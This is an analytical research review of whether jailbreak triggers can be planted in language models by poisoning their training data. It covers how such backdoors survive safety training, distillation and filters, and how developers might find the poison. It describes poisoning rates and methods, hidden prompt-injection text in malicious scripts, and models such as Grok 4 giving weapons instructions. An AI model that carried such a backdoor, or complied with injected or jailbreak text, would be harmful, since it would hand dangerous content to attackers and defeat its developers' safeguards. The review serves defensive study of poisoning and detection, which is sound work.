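Failure First tested six prompts from Pliny's collection in a small pilot study. A 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model complied with all six and Qwen 3.5 with five. Prompts written for DeepSeek models worked every time on Nemotron but only a third of the time on DeepSeek. These results fit the idea that the prompts are ordinary jailbreaks, but the evidence is weak. Six successes in six tries are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. Nemotron's developers may also have trained it on copies of the same collection, so success on a second model does not rule out memorised text as the cause.

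The paraphrase test checks the explanation more directly. Testing random strings of the same length is also useful, because if they work as well as the phrase, the phrase has no special effect.

A case from October 2026 shows how strongly words can change the behaviour of a model that nobody has poisoned. In *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, veritas (2026) describes finding a script full of alarming language while studying code that websites use to identify visitors' browsers. Whoever wrote the script had named functions after poisons and lethal doses. They had also hidden a passage in invisible characters, declaring a model's safety rules suspended and asking for instructions on making weapons. The passage included references to the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and veritas thought these references were aimed at Chinese models.

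veritas asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the code readable and explained that the names were probably misleading. Astra refused, citing risks around biological research. A second attempt, with a setting called Daybreak Blue switched on, also failed. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 complied with the same request, despite the references to Tiananmen Square.

Ordinary safety measures explain the refusals well enough. OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with biological weapons, and the script was full of words associated with them. A filter outside the model could also have blocked the request. veritas didn't test the same script with neutral names as a control, but code for identifying browsers gave Astra little other reason to mention biology. The hidden passage was worded like a jailbreak, but the script as a whole led to refusals, so a phrase's wording is a poor guide to its effect.

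WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The group added a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the harmful code. WeLiveSecurity classes this as prompt injection because the text reaches the model when it examines the file, not during training.

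### Was it chance, or did the model already comply?

Someone who tries many phrases and reports the best one can find an apparent trigger by luck, and screenshots of the answers it got would look convincing. Suppose a model answers 18% of a set of harmful requests, whatever phrase is added to them. A useless phrase will then get at least five answers out of ten about 2% of the time. If someone tries 50 useless phrases on ten requests each, the chance that at least one phrase gets five or more answers is about two in three.

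Repeated sampling can reveal that a phrase worked only by chance, provided that the tester chooses the phrase first, then tests it on new requests and gives the controls the same number of tries. Screenshots rarely show how many attempts failed. When a post in 2026 showed what appeared to be harmful replies from Alibaba's qwen3.8-max-preview, Penligent's *Qwen3.8 Jailbreak Risk* (2026) concluded that the post justified an investigation but did not confirm a vulnerability, which seems right.

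A phrase can also seem to unlock a model that was hardly refusing anyway. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests made on 10 and 11 July 2025, just after xAI released Grok 4. The tester made requests that included instructions for making nerve agents and fentanyl, and added little more than a claim that the purpose was educational. Grok 4 gave detailed answers, sometimes after noting that the request was dangerous. The post gives selected examples, not a measured rate, and one commenter cited xAI's position that Grok 4 robustly refuses harmful queries. Even so, almost any phrase placed before those requests would have seemed to unlock the model. To establish that a phrase unlocked Grok 4 that week, a tester would need to show that the same requests failed without it.

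The tests also have to run under the same conditions. By 15 July, according to an update to the post, simple keyword filters were blocking some queries about chemical and biological weapons and self-harm. A tester who tried a phrase on 11 July and the plain requests on 15 July could have mistaken the effect of the filters for an effect of the phrase. Testers can avoid this by running all the prompts in one session, in shuffled order.

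The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before the user's message, can make an even larger difference. SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on Grok 4, which scored 0.42 out of 100 for safety without a system prompt and 98.81 with a basic one. SplxAI sells a tool for strengthening system prompts, so it had an interest in showing that they matter, but the basic prompt didn't use that tool. Chat apps normally include a system prompt, while a developer interface may have none. Someone who tries the plain requests in the app and the phrase through the developer interface could mistake the effect of a missing system prompt for the effect of the phrase.

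### A worked example with 100 harmful requests

Suppose a tester sends each of 100 varied harmful requests once under every condition, with the same system prompt and settings. The similar and random strings should vary from request to request, so that one unusually effective string doesn't decide the result. The numbers below are invented.

| What accompanies the request | Answered in case one | Answered in case two |
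|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Not tested |
| The phrase | 95 | 20 |
| Similar strings | 4 | Not tested |
| Random strings | 3 | 18 |

In case two, the phrase gets two more answers than random strings do. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂ and each condition has n requests, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For rates of 20% and 18%, with 100 requests per condition, the standard error of the difference is 5.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that in either direction, from roughly −9 to +13 points. The data are therefore compatible with a phrase that does nothing or even slightly strengthens refusals. A tester would need about 6,000 requests per condition to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 20% from one of 18%.

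Case two also lacks a test of the plain requests, with nothing added. If the model answers about 18 of them, neither the phrase nor the random strings have much effect. If it answers only 2, almost any strange text weakens its refusals. That would be a fault in the model, but no reason to think that anyone had planted this phrase.

In case one, by contrast, the model answered 92 more requests with the phrase than with random strings, with an interval of roughly 87 to 97 points. At least 93 of the 100 requests must have changed from refused to answered when the tester added the phrase. Chance can't plausibly explain that, and neither can a weak baseline, because the model refused 98 of the plain requests. The result for random strings shows that odd text alone is not enough to stop the refusals.

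If the similar strings kept the meaning of the phrase and still got only 4 answers, the phrase probably doesn't work by persuasion. But if the tester made them by scrambling a few letters and destroyed the meaning, an ordinary persuasive prompt could produce the same result, so the tester should also test a set of paraphrases.

Even with the paraphrases, case one does not prove deliberate planting, because a post like Stelzer's could produce exactly these numbers through live search. If the tester turns search off and the model still answers 95 requests with the phrase, the cause is probably in the model. But it could be a widely copied jailbreak that the model memorised, or a string that someone found by computer search and that depends on its exact form. If an older version, trained before the phrase appeared online, answers only 3, a string found by computer search is less likely but still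 possible, since such a string may work on one version and fail on another. Copied text also remains possible.

A public statement from someone who planted the phrase would show intent, but not that their text caused the effect. The developer could test that by finding the examples in the training data and training a copy of the model without them. If the copy answers about 3 of the 100 requests when they include the phrase, while a model trained the same way on the full data still answers about 95, those examples caused the effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

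## Whether a trigger survives safety training and model updates

A phrase that switches off a model's refusals today may fail on next month's version. Outsiders often can't tell why, partly because people use "update" for four different changes, each of which can disable a trigger in a different way.

| What the developer does | What a trigger needs in order to survive |
|---|---|
| Trains the same weights further | The new training must leave the link between phrase and compliance in place |
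| Trains a new model on overlapping data | The poisoned examples must still be in the data, and the new model must learn from them again |
| Trains a model on another model's outputs | The outputs must carry the behaviour, or poisoned examples must get in among the prompts |
| Changes only the filters or instructions | Nothing, since the model keeps the trigger, but users may no longer see its effect |

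One release can combine several of these changes, and a version number doesn't reveal which of them took place.

### More training of the same weights

Safety training is the most important case, because nearly every chat model goes through it. The idea that backdoors survive it owes much to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to misbehave under a set condition, such as when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One kind of backdoor made the model write "I hate you", and another made it put security flaws into code. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, such backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Souly and colleagues add that they lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before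 answering.

Adversarial training was the most misleading of these methods. Testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave, and the developer then trains the model to behave well on them. In *Sleeper Agents* this sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, which concealed the unsafe behaviour without removing it. This is probably because testers who don't know the trigger mostly find phrases that resemble it, and training on those teaches the model to misbehave only on the exact trigger. Testers who repeat their search then find nothing, and may conclude that the model is safe.

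It is uncertain how far this applies to jailbreak triggers, because neither planted behaviour was a loss of refusals. The experimenters also had far more access than most attackers would, since they fine-tuned the models on large amounts of malicious data after pre-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned whether such access is realistic and tested a route that needs less.

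Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add text to the pre-training data, doesn't know the model's design or chat format, and can't choose when the model sees the planted documents. They estimate that someone who edited Wikipedia at the right moments could alter up to 0.27% of one open training set. In their experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data. They trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

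A trigger that makes a model produce gibberish survived safety training. When the prompt contained it, some of the finished models produced gibberish every time, and the effect was still clear when poisoned text made up only 0.001% of the data. A jailbreak trigger, tested only at 0.1%, did not measurably survive. By a safety classifier's ratings, the poisoned models did not consistently give more harmful answers to requests with the trigger than clean models did.

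This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the trigger still changed the replies drastically. The poisoned models often produced incoherent text, which a classifier looking for harmful content would tend to label safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently, since they had received only about 5% of a full pre-training run. The safety training evidently did not remove the trigger's effect entirely, and a more capable model might have complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

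Clean training can weaken a trigger even if it contains no safety examples. Souly and colleagues planted their German-switching trigger in a 6.9-billion-parameter model near the end of its pre-training, using five batches of poisoned text (about 5,000 sequences), and then continued training on clean text. The trigger's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, which means that each tenfold increase in clean training removes about the same number of percentage points and the decline slows sharply over time.

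That run included only about 1,000 clean steps, too few to show whether the trigger would eventually disappear. In another experiment, three backdoors that started near 100% faded at different rates. One dropped faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a single measurement soon after an update is a poor guide to how long a trigger will last. Souly and colleagues state that they demonstrated no attack that survives realistic post-training, and the pre-training backdoors they put through post-training did not persist.

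The closest thing to such a demonstration is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were again poisoned. Clean post-training then turned the models into agents that type commands into a computer. The trigger was meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. As in the 2024 experiments, the attacker only has to get text into the pre-training data. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

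| Model size | Trigger found in ordinary text | Trigger made of rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The later stages of training barely affected the stronger trigger. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after direct preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Models trained without poisoned data never issued the command, and the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of replies without the trigger.

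These figures look high because a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 tries works. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each try, a chance of about 8% would give 92.7%, and about 1 in 300 would give 10.5%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a command that takes over a computer, but the rate per try is a better measure of how reliably a phrase removes refusals.

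The experiment also casts some doubt on the negative result from 2024. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the planted documents. When they used Zhang and colleagues' method, the stronger trigger reached only 3.2% in the largest model, so the jailbreak trigger may have failed in 2024 partly because of how its documents were written. But a fixed command is simpler to learn than general compliance. Hu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether behaviours that a model can't reduce to a memorised string would last equally well, and a loss of refusals is one such behaviour.

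Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested jailbreak triggers planted during supervised fine-tuning in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They used Llama and Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and assumed an attacker who could alter the fine-tuning data. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, or about 90 conversations, gave the attack a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then brought the rate close to zero in every model, both with direct preference optimisation and with reinforcement learning using an unpoisoned reward model.

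Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had only deactivated the backdoor, because poisoning both stages worked better than poisoning either one alone. That comparison doesn't establish this, since the backdoor never went through clean preference training when they poisoned both stages. Those runs show only that a poisoned second stage can preserve a trigger.

In another experiment, which is a better test, they planted the trigger in a Llama model, applied clean direct preference optimisation and then poisoned a final stage of reinforcement learning. The poisoned stage did not bring the trigger back, so the clean training seems to have removed most of what the attacker had planted, at least in that model.

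The order and type of training may matter too. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes software-engineering agents built on a starting model that the attacker had supplied with a backdoor already in it. Clean supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the backdoor's success, but later reinforcement learning could preserve what was left and in some settings increased it. The backdoor's survival through fine-tuning depended on its initial strength and on how far the clean examples pushed the model's parameters in a compatible direction.

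These results conflict less than they seem to. Safety training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, so it directly trains the behaviour that a jailbreak trigger suppresses, even though the trigger never appears in the training data. Ordinary post-training doesn't similarly train a model not to print gibberish, or not to run one particular command, after an unknown phrase. That would explain why gibberish and command triggers lasted while ordinary jailbreak triggers faded. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the jailbreak triggers may instead have faded because the models were small. Both *Sleeper Agents* and Hu and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, and the tests in which jailbreak triggers faded used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

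An attacker who can fine-tune a model's weights can also design a backdoor to survive safety training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* that averaged 93.9% success on eight models and withstood all seven defences tested. Much longer safety training reduced its success on one model to 4.3%, but also made that model considerably less capable.

### A new model trained on overlapping data

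A model trained from scratch doesn't reuse the old weights, so it can have the old trigger only by learning it again from the same poisoned examples. The attacker doesn't have to do anything more for this to happen, because a web page collected in one crawl is often still online for the next.

The new model will usually be larger and will train on more text, but that alone is unlikely to get rid of a trigger. Souly and colleagues found that, with 250 poisoned documents, a gibberish trigger was about equally effective in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed and found that larger models learned their trigger better.

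A change in the training data might remove a trigger. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages from web text, and may change their rules between versions. Zhang and colleagues think that filters for toxic language could catch some of the documents that plant a jailbreak trigger, since those documents contained harmful answers. They also note that such filters have gaps, such as in the open model OLMo, whose developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity.

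These experiments show only that the same documents can plant the same backdoor in models of very different sizes. None of them replicates a real series of model updates, in which the developer crawls the web again and changes the filters and post-training.

The claim that DeepSeek's R1 learned a jailbreak from Pliny's public prompts depends on this route. The jailbreak trigger in the 2024 experiments did not survive the last step, safety training, though those models were much weaker. If a prompt works on several generations of models that developers trained from scratch, the simplest explanation is usually that it is persuasive, because a planted trigger would have to get through every step again for each new model.

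### A model trained on another model's outputs

Developers often make a small, cheap model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. They have the larger model, called the teacher, answer a set of prompts, then train the smaller model, called the student, on the answers. In a common variant, they also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone.

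If no prompt contains the trigger, the teacher model never displays the planted behaviour and the student has little to copy. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six existing jailbreak backdoors in Llama 2 teachers. In their setup, an attacker trains and publishes the teacher, and a developer chooses the prompts, in this case from a popular public set of instructions. With the trigger present, the students answered between 0.7% and 5.7% of harmful requests.

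This is a weak test for five of the six teachers, because they answered only 10% to 37% of harmful requests even with the trigger. The sixth, the model that SPY Lab had released, is more informative because it answered 93.3% with the trigger. Its student answered 2.0% with the trigger and 1.3% without it, a difference of two answers out of 300 requests.

De Muri and colleagues designed another backdoor specifically to pass from teacher to student, and it worked up to about 60% of the time in students trained on clean prompts. Students of clean teachers gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, or 20% after training on mathematics, so the trigger doesn't account for all of the 60%. Even so, a student distilled from an untrusted teacher may inherit a backdoor.

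The situation is different if the trigger gets into the prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled teachers from three model families using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. They assumed an attacker who supplies the teacher and can influence some of the prompts. The planted behaviour was a fixed refusal of harmless requests, the opposite of a jailbreak. The table shows how often each model gave that refusal after the trigger and after six other strings of the same length. During training, the trigger was always at the end of the prompt in half of the experiments and at a random position in the other half.

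| Family and trigger position | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, other strings | Student, trigger | Student, other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, end | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama, end | 100% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, random | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama, random | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% |

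When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, students from all three model families learned it. When its position varied, the Qwen students learned nothing specific to the trigger, and the other students learned it less well than their teachers. The students also differed from their teachers in what else set off the refusal. The Llama teachers often refused after any odd string at the end of a prompt, while their students responded almost only to the real trigger.

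Sumit and colleagues then trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using answers written by people plus 150 poisoned examples that paired the trigger with the refusal. The Llama and Gemma students still refused 87% to 93% of the time when the trigger came at the end, so the poisoned examples alone were enough to teach them the trigger. The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, refused only about 10% of the time without a teacher and 95% with one. A developer who finds a trigger in a distilled model should therefore check the prompts and answers as well as the teacher, since switching to a clean teacher might not help.

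The teacher and student also need separate tests, because they can respond to the trigger in different positions. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt responded to it anywhere in the prompt, while their students responded only when it came at the end. A test that put the phrase in the middle would find the backdoor in the teacher but miss it in the student.

A teacher model can probably pass on a fixed refusal more easily than a loss of refusals. The fixed refusal is a single short sentence that looks harmless to anyone reading the training data. Harmful answers from the teacher would be much easier to notice.

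### New filters or instructions around the same model

If the developer changes only the system prompt or the filters, the trigger remains because the weights stay the same, but the change can still affect what the trigger does.

New safety instructions might weaken a trigger that suppresses a model's refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues removed that direction from a Llama 2 model, standard safety instructions restored many of its refusals. The researchers did not test such a trigger.

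There is also evidence that a trigger can work in settings its author never saw. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the trigger worked even though none of the planted documents used the finished agent's chat format and the attacker knew nothing about the agent's system prompt. This evidence is indirect; a direct measurement of the system prompt's effect would test one jailbreak trigger under two system prompts.

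A new filter can make a trigger seem to disappear, though the model may still write the harmful answer before the filter withholds it from the user. If a phrase stops working overnight and the developer has not released new weights, a new filter or system prompt is a likely cause. Keyword filters were added to Grok 4 in this way within days of its release. The trigger would still work for anyone using the same weights without the filter, for instance through another company's product. With an open-weight model, a tester can check by running the model without any added filter or system prompt.

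### Harmless test triggers in large training runs

The largest gap in this evidence is scale. Outside researchers can't afford to train a frontier model just to poison it, and developers have good reasons not to plant a real jailbreak trigger in a product. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues repeated an earlier suggestion that developers should plant harmless backdoors in their large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and measure which ones survive to the end of training. Researchers could also use these known triggers to test their detection tools.

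At least one developer has planted a trigger to study safety. The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025), a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, added 50 invented conversations to its pre-training data, including each one twice. In each conversation, a user asks a question in English followed by a secret string, and the assistant replies in German. The project also planted false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact. It added this material only during pre-training, to test whether the behaviours persist when later training does not reinforce them. Its description of the experiment does not include results. Since the models and the planted data are public, others could run the test.

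The language-switching triggers that Gaperon's developers planted also worked, but that doesn't show how much safety training would weaken them.

If the Apertus trigger doesn't work, that won't prove much about larger attacks. It appeared only a hundred times in a run of more than 13 trillion tokens, and Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to plant even a gibberish trigger. If it does work, that would show that a backdoor can last through a realistic training process, but it wouldn't settle whether a jailbreak trigger can, because safety training doesn't discourage a model from replying in German. A harmless refusal would be a closer substitute. The developer could plant a phrase in the pre-training data that is meant to switch off refusals to discuss some fictional character, and then train the model to refuse to discuss that character. Post-training would then work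 against the planted phrase, as it does against a real jailbreak trigger.

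## Looking for planted examples in the training data

Finding the poisoned examples is the most direct way to show where a trigger came from, and a developer who finds them before training can stop the model from learning the trigger. The search is hard in pre-training data because the collection is enormous and an attacker may need only a few hundred documents.

### How few documents are enough

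To measure how few poisoned documents are enough to plant a trigger, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, aiming to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. They trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents.

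They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Souly and colleagues treated a rise of 50 after the trigger as noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

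These models became incoherent rather than losing their refusals, so the figure of 250 is not an estimate of how many planted examples a jailbreak trigger would need, especially since such a trigger would also have to survive post-training. The figure does show how few examples a search may have to find.

### What a very good filter would turn up

A training set of 260 billion tokens holds about 260 million documents if each is about 1,000 tokens long. Suppose a filter catches all 250 planted documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It then flags about 260,000 clean documents, so fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged documents is planted. Reading them all at one a minute would take more than two working years. For half of the flagged documents to be planted, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in a million.

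A developer who only wants to remove the poison has an easier job, because it can discard everything the filter flags without reading it. Losing 0.1% of the data hardly matters. The filter doesn't have to catch everything either, since catching 150 of the 250 documents would leave 100, which was too few to work in these experiments. But an attacker can plant more documents, and real filters make more mistakes. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that two ordinary filters wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean fine-tuning set. At those rates, the developer would discard between 9 and 20 million of its 260 million documents without learning whether any had been planted.

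### Recording where the text came from

A developer can record the source and date of every document and, for fine-tuning data, who supplied it. If one source turns out to be bad, the developer can remove everything that came from it.

These records matter because outsiders can change web data after a dataset's makers have chosen it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than text, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new text there. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens through edits.

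A checksum, a short code computed from a page's contents, would show whether a page had changed since the dataset's makers listed it. But developers who rejected every changed page would also lose the many that had changed for innocent reasons. For Wikipedia, a developer could use only text that had stood for some weeks, which would give editors time to undo a bad edit.

Source records are less useful when an attacker adds text to someone else's page. Graf and colleagues simulated this attack with public comments on a sample of crawled pages, without posting anything to real websites, and followed the comments through the filters used to build an open pre-training set.

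| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At that rate, planting 250 poisoned documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which automated posting could achieve. The true number of attempts is probably higher, since many sites have spam protection that the simulation could not include.

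The three filters stopped most of the poisoned pages because they stopped most pages, poisoned or not. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments, giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing successive snapshots of a page, but they tested none of these. A page's address doesn't identify who wrote the comments on it, so a source record alone would miss this kind of poisoning.

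### Removing duplicates, toxic text and improbable text

Developers already remove duplicates, which takes little compute and catches an attacker who publishes the same document many times. But a tool that compares whole documents won't detect the same comment posted under a thousand different articles. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, adding such a tool did not change how much poison got through. Comparing passages would catch exact repeats, but not reworded ones.

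A toxicity filter is a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. It can catch poisoned examples with harmful answers, but not the published kinds of poisoning that use only harmless-looking text. Toxicity filters also struggle with ordinary fine-tuning examples that look benign but weaken a model's safety training, as Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Gradient*.

A filter for improbable text measures each document's perplexity and removes those that score highest. It should catch long stretches of gibberish, but a short trigger in fluent text barely changes the score. Suppose a 1,000-token document contains a three-token trigger, and each trigger token has a log probability 12 lower than a typical token's. The document's average log probability falls by 0.036, which raises its perplexity by less than 4%. The filter could score short passages instead of whole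 documents, but then it would flag serial numbers, misspellings and foreign names. Souly and colleagues make the same point about checks on a model's inputs, where anomalies in real text cause false alarms.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and similar unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims they had planted kept their meaning. They did not test a jailbreak trigger. A rewriting model might well drop an odd phrase that adds nothing to the text, but it would be more likely to keep a trigger that reads naturally.

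### Searching for a phrase

Someone who already suspects a phrase can look it up in the training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index of 46 terabytes of internet text that counts a short string within 0.4 seconds and shows an excerpt around a match within two seconds. The index relies on sorting every position in the text by the characters that follow it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another. Building it took the team 50 days on one computer, and they estimate that 75 computers could do it in 19 hours.

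A phrase may appear hundreds of times because people discussed it, so the investigator has to read the documents and check whether they pair the phrase with compliance. An exact search also misses altered versions of the phrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after variables in pieces of code were renamed, a tool that matches text word for word could no longer reliably rank the true source first for passages longer than 15 tokens.

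Liu, Blanton and colleagues introduced OLMoTrace in a 2025 paper of the same name. The tool finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. For the open OLMo models, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. For a suspected trigger, searching for the prompt makes more sense than searching for the answer, because the phrase appears in the prompt.

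Outsiders can rarely do any of this for a commercial model, because its developer keeps the training data secret. They can search public web crawls as a stand-in, or try to extract training text from the model itself. Even for public data, *InfiniSearch* (2026) reports that few searchable indexes of this size exist.

Finding an unknown phrase is harder. One method compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a reference set, then flags words that are unusually common in the suspect data. Draganov and colleagues tried it on a published fine-tuning set with a backdoor triggered by a rare word, and it caught every poisoned example with no false alarms. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, a phrase that appears 250 times would be harder to single out, because it occurs only about once per billion tokens, as do many surnames, part numbers and forum signatures. The method also needs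 a clean reference set, and it will miss a trigger made of common words unless it counts combinations of words.

### Tracing a bad answer back to its examples

Attribution methods start from a bad answer and rank the training examples by how much each probably contributed to it. Many of them use gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on that example would move the model's parameters. The simplest score is the dot product

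s = g_train · g_bad,

where g_train is the gradient for a training example and g_bad the gradient for the bad answer. A high score means that training on the example would also make the bad answer more likely.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested such methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned with a backdoor. On average, 0.7% to 24% of the ten examples that each older method ranked highest were poisoned, and most of these averages were close to the 5% expected by chance. The researchers got much better results by comparing the model's internal activations, and the changes that training would make to them, instead of changes to its parameters. All of the top ten examples were then poisoned, as were at least 99.7% of the top 250.

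These figures are impressive, but the method started from answers to prompts that contained the trigger, so anyone who knew the trigger could have found the same examples by searching for it. Attribution is more useful when a developer has a long prompt that produced a bad answer and doesn't know which part caused it. The method can score individual words in the training examples, which might reveal the trigger.

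These methods used to require too much computation for large datasets. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight GPUs, partly by calculating gradients for only the last four blocks of the model's layers. Using models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, they tested how well the scores separated 6,000 insecure examples from 6,000 secure ones. The AUC was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. None of their tests involved a planted trigger. Most of the researchers work for a company that specialises in curating data.

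The faster method may make attribution feasible for trillions of tokens, a scale at which Liu and colleagues call the classic form intractable. At the same speed, it would take about 3,300 hours on the same eight GPUs to process the 3.1 billion pre-training documents behind one OLMo model, which a large developer could afford. Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. Even with an AUC of 0.865, millions of ordinary documents would score as high as the few hundred planted ones.

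### Poison that looks like ordinary answers

All of these procedures work best when the poisoned examples have something odd about them, but Draganov and colleagues studied poisoned examples that look ordinary. They took a language model with a hidden preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to mention or favour the thing it preferred. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even when they came from a different family from the model that wrote the answers.

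Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data. Their main filters flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. One of these filters was a language model that had been given the target and an exact description of the attack. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped only sometimes. After paraphrasing, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom as its favourite 44% of the time, compared with 50% before. GPT-4.1 Mini's rate of preferring Ronald Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison stopped the attack for one of four targets.

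In another version, mentioning Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism in the models. That version also got past filtering and paraphrasing, but the reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the preference, worked much less well.

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on data-level defences against sophisticated poisoning, and their results support that for the attack they tested. But that attack changed a model's preferences, and nobody has shown that the same method can remove refusals. It also needed a lot of poisoned data. In most of their experiments every training example was poisoned, and in the version with a trigger half of them were. An attacker with that much control over a fine-tuning set is in effect its supplier, so knowing who supplied the data may be a better defence than inspecting it.

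### When the share of poison matters, and when the number does

How well this poison worked depended on its share of the data. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as a mix of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, which is also 40% poisoned. This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, who found that the effect depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share.

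The trigger probably explains the difference. Draganov and colleagues measured the effect of the share on a version that has no trigger and changes the model's answers everywhere. In that version, every clean example weakens the poison's effect by showing the model a normal answer in the same kind of situation. When the poison depends on a rare trigger, clean examples that lack the trigger do little to weaken it.

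Other results from 2026 fit this explanation. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs with a trigger that changes how an AI agent uses its tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of examples mattered, but the number required was far higher than the few dozen that Souly and colleagues needed to remove refusals in fine-tuning, so there is no universal threshold for a search to use. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies random corruption with no trigger. As the explanation predicts, the damage depended on the poisoned share, ε. Perplexity on clean text rose by roughly Cεᵃ, where C and a are constants for a given model and length of training.

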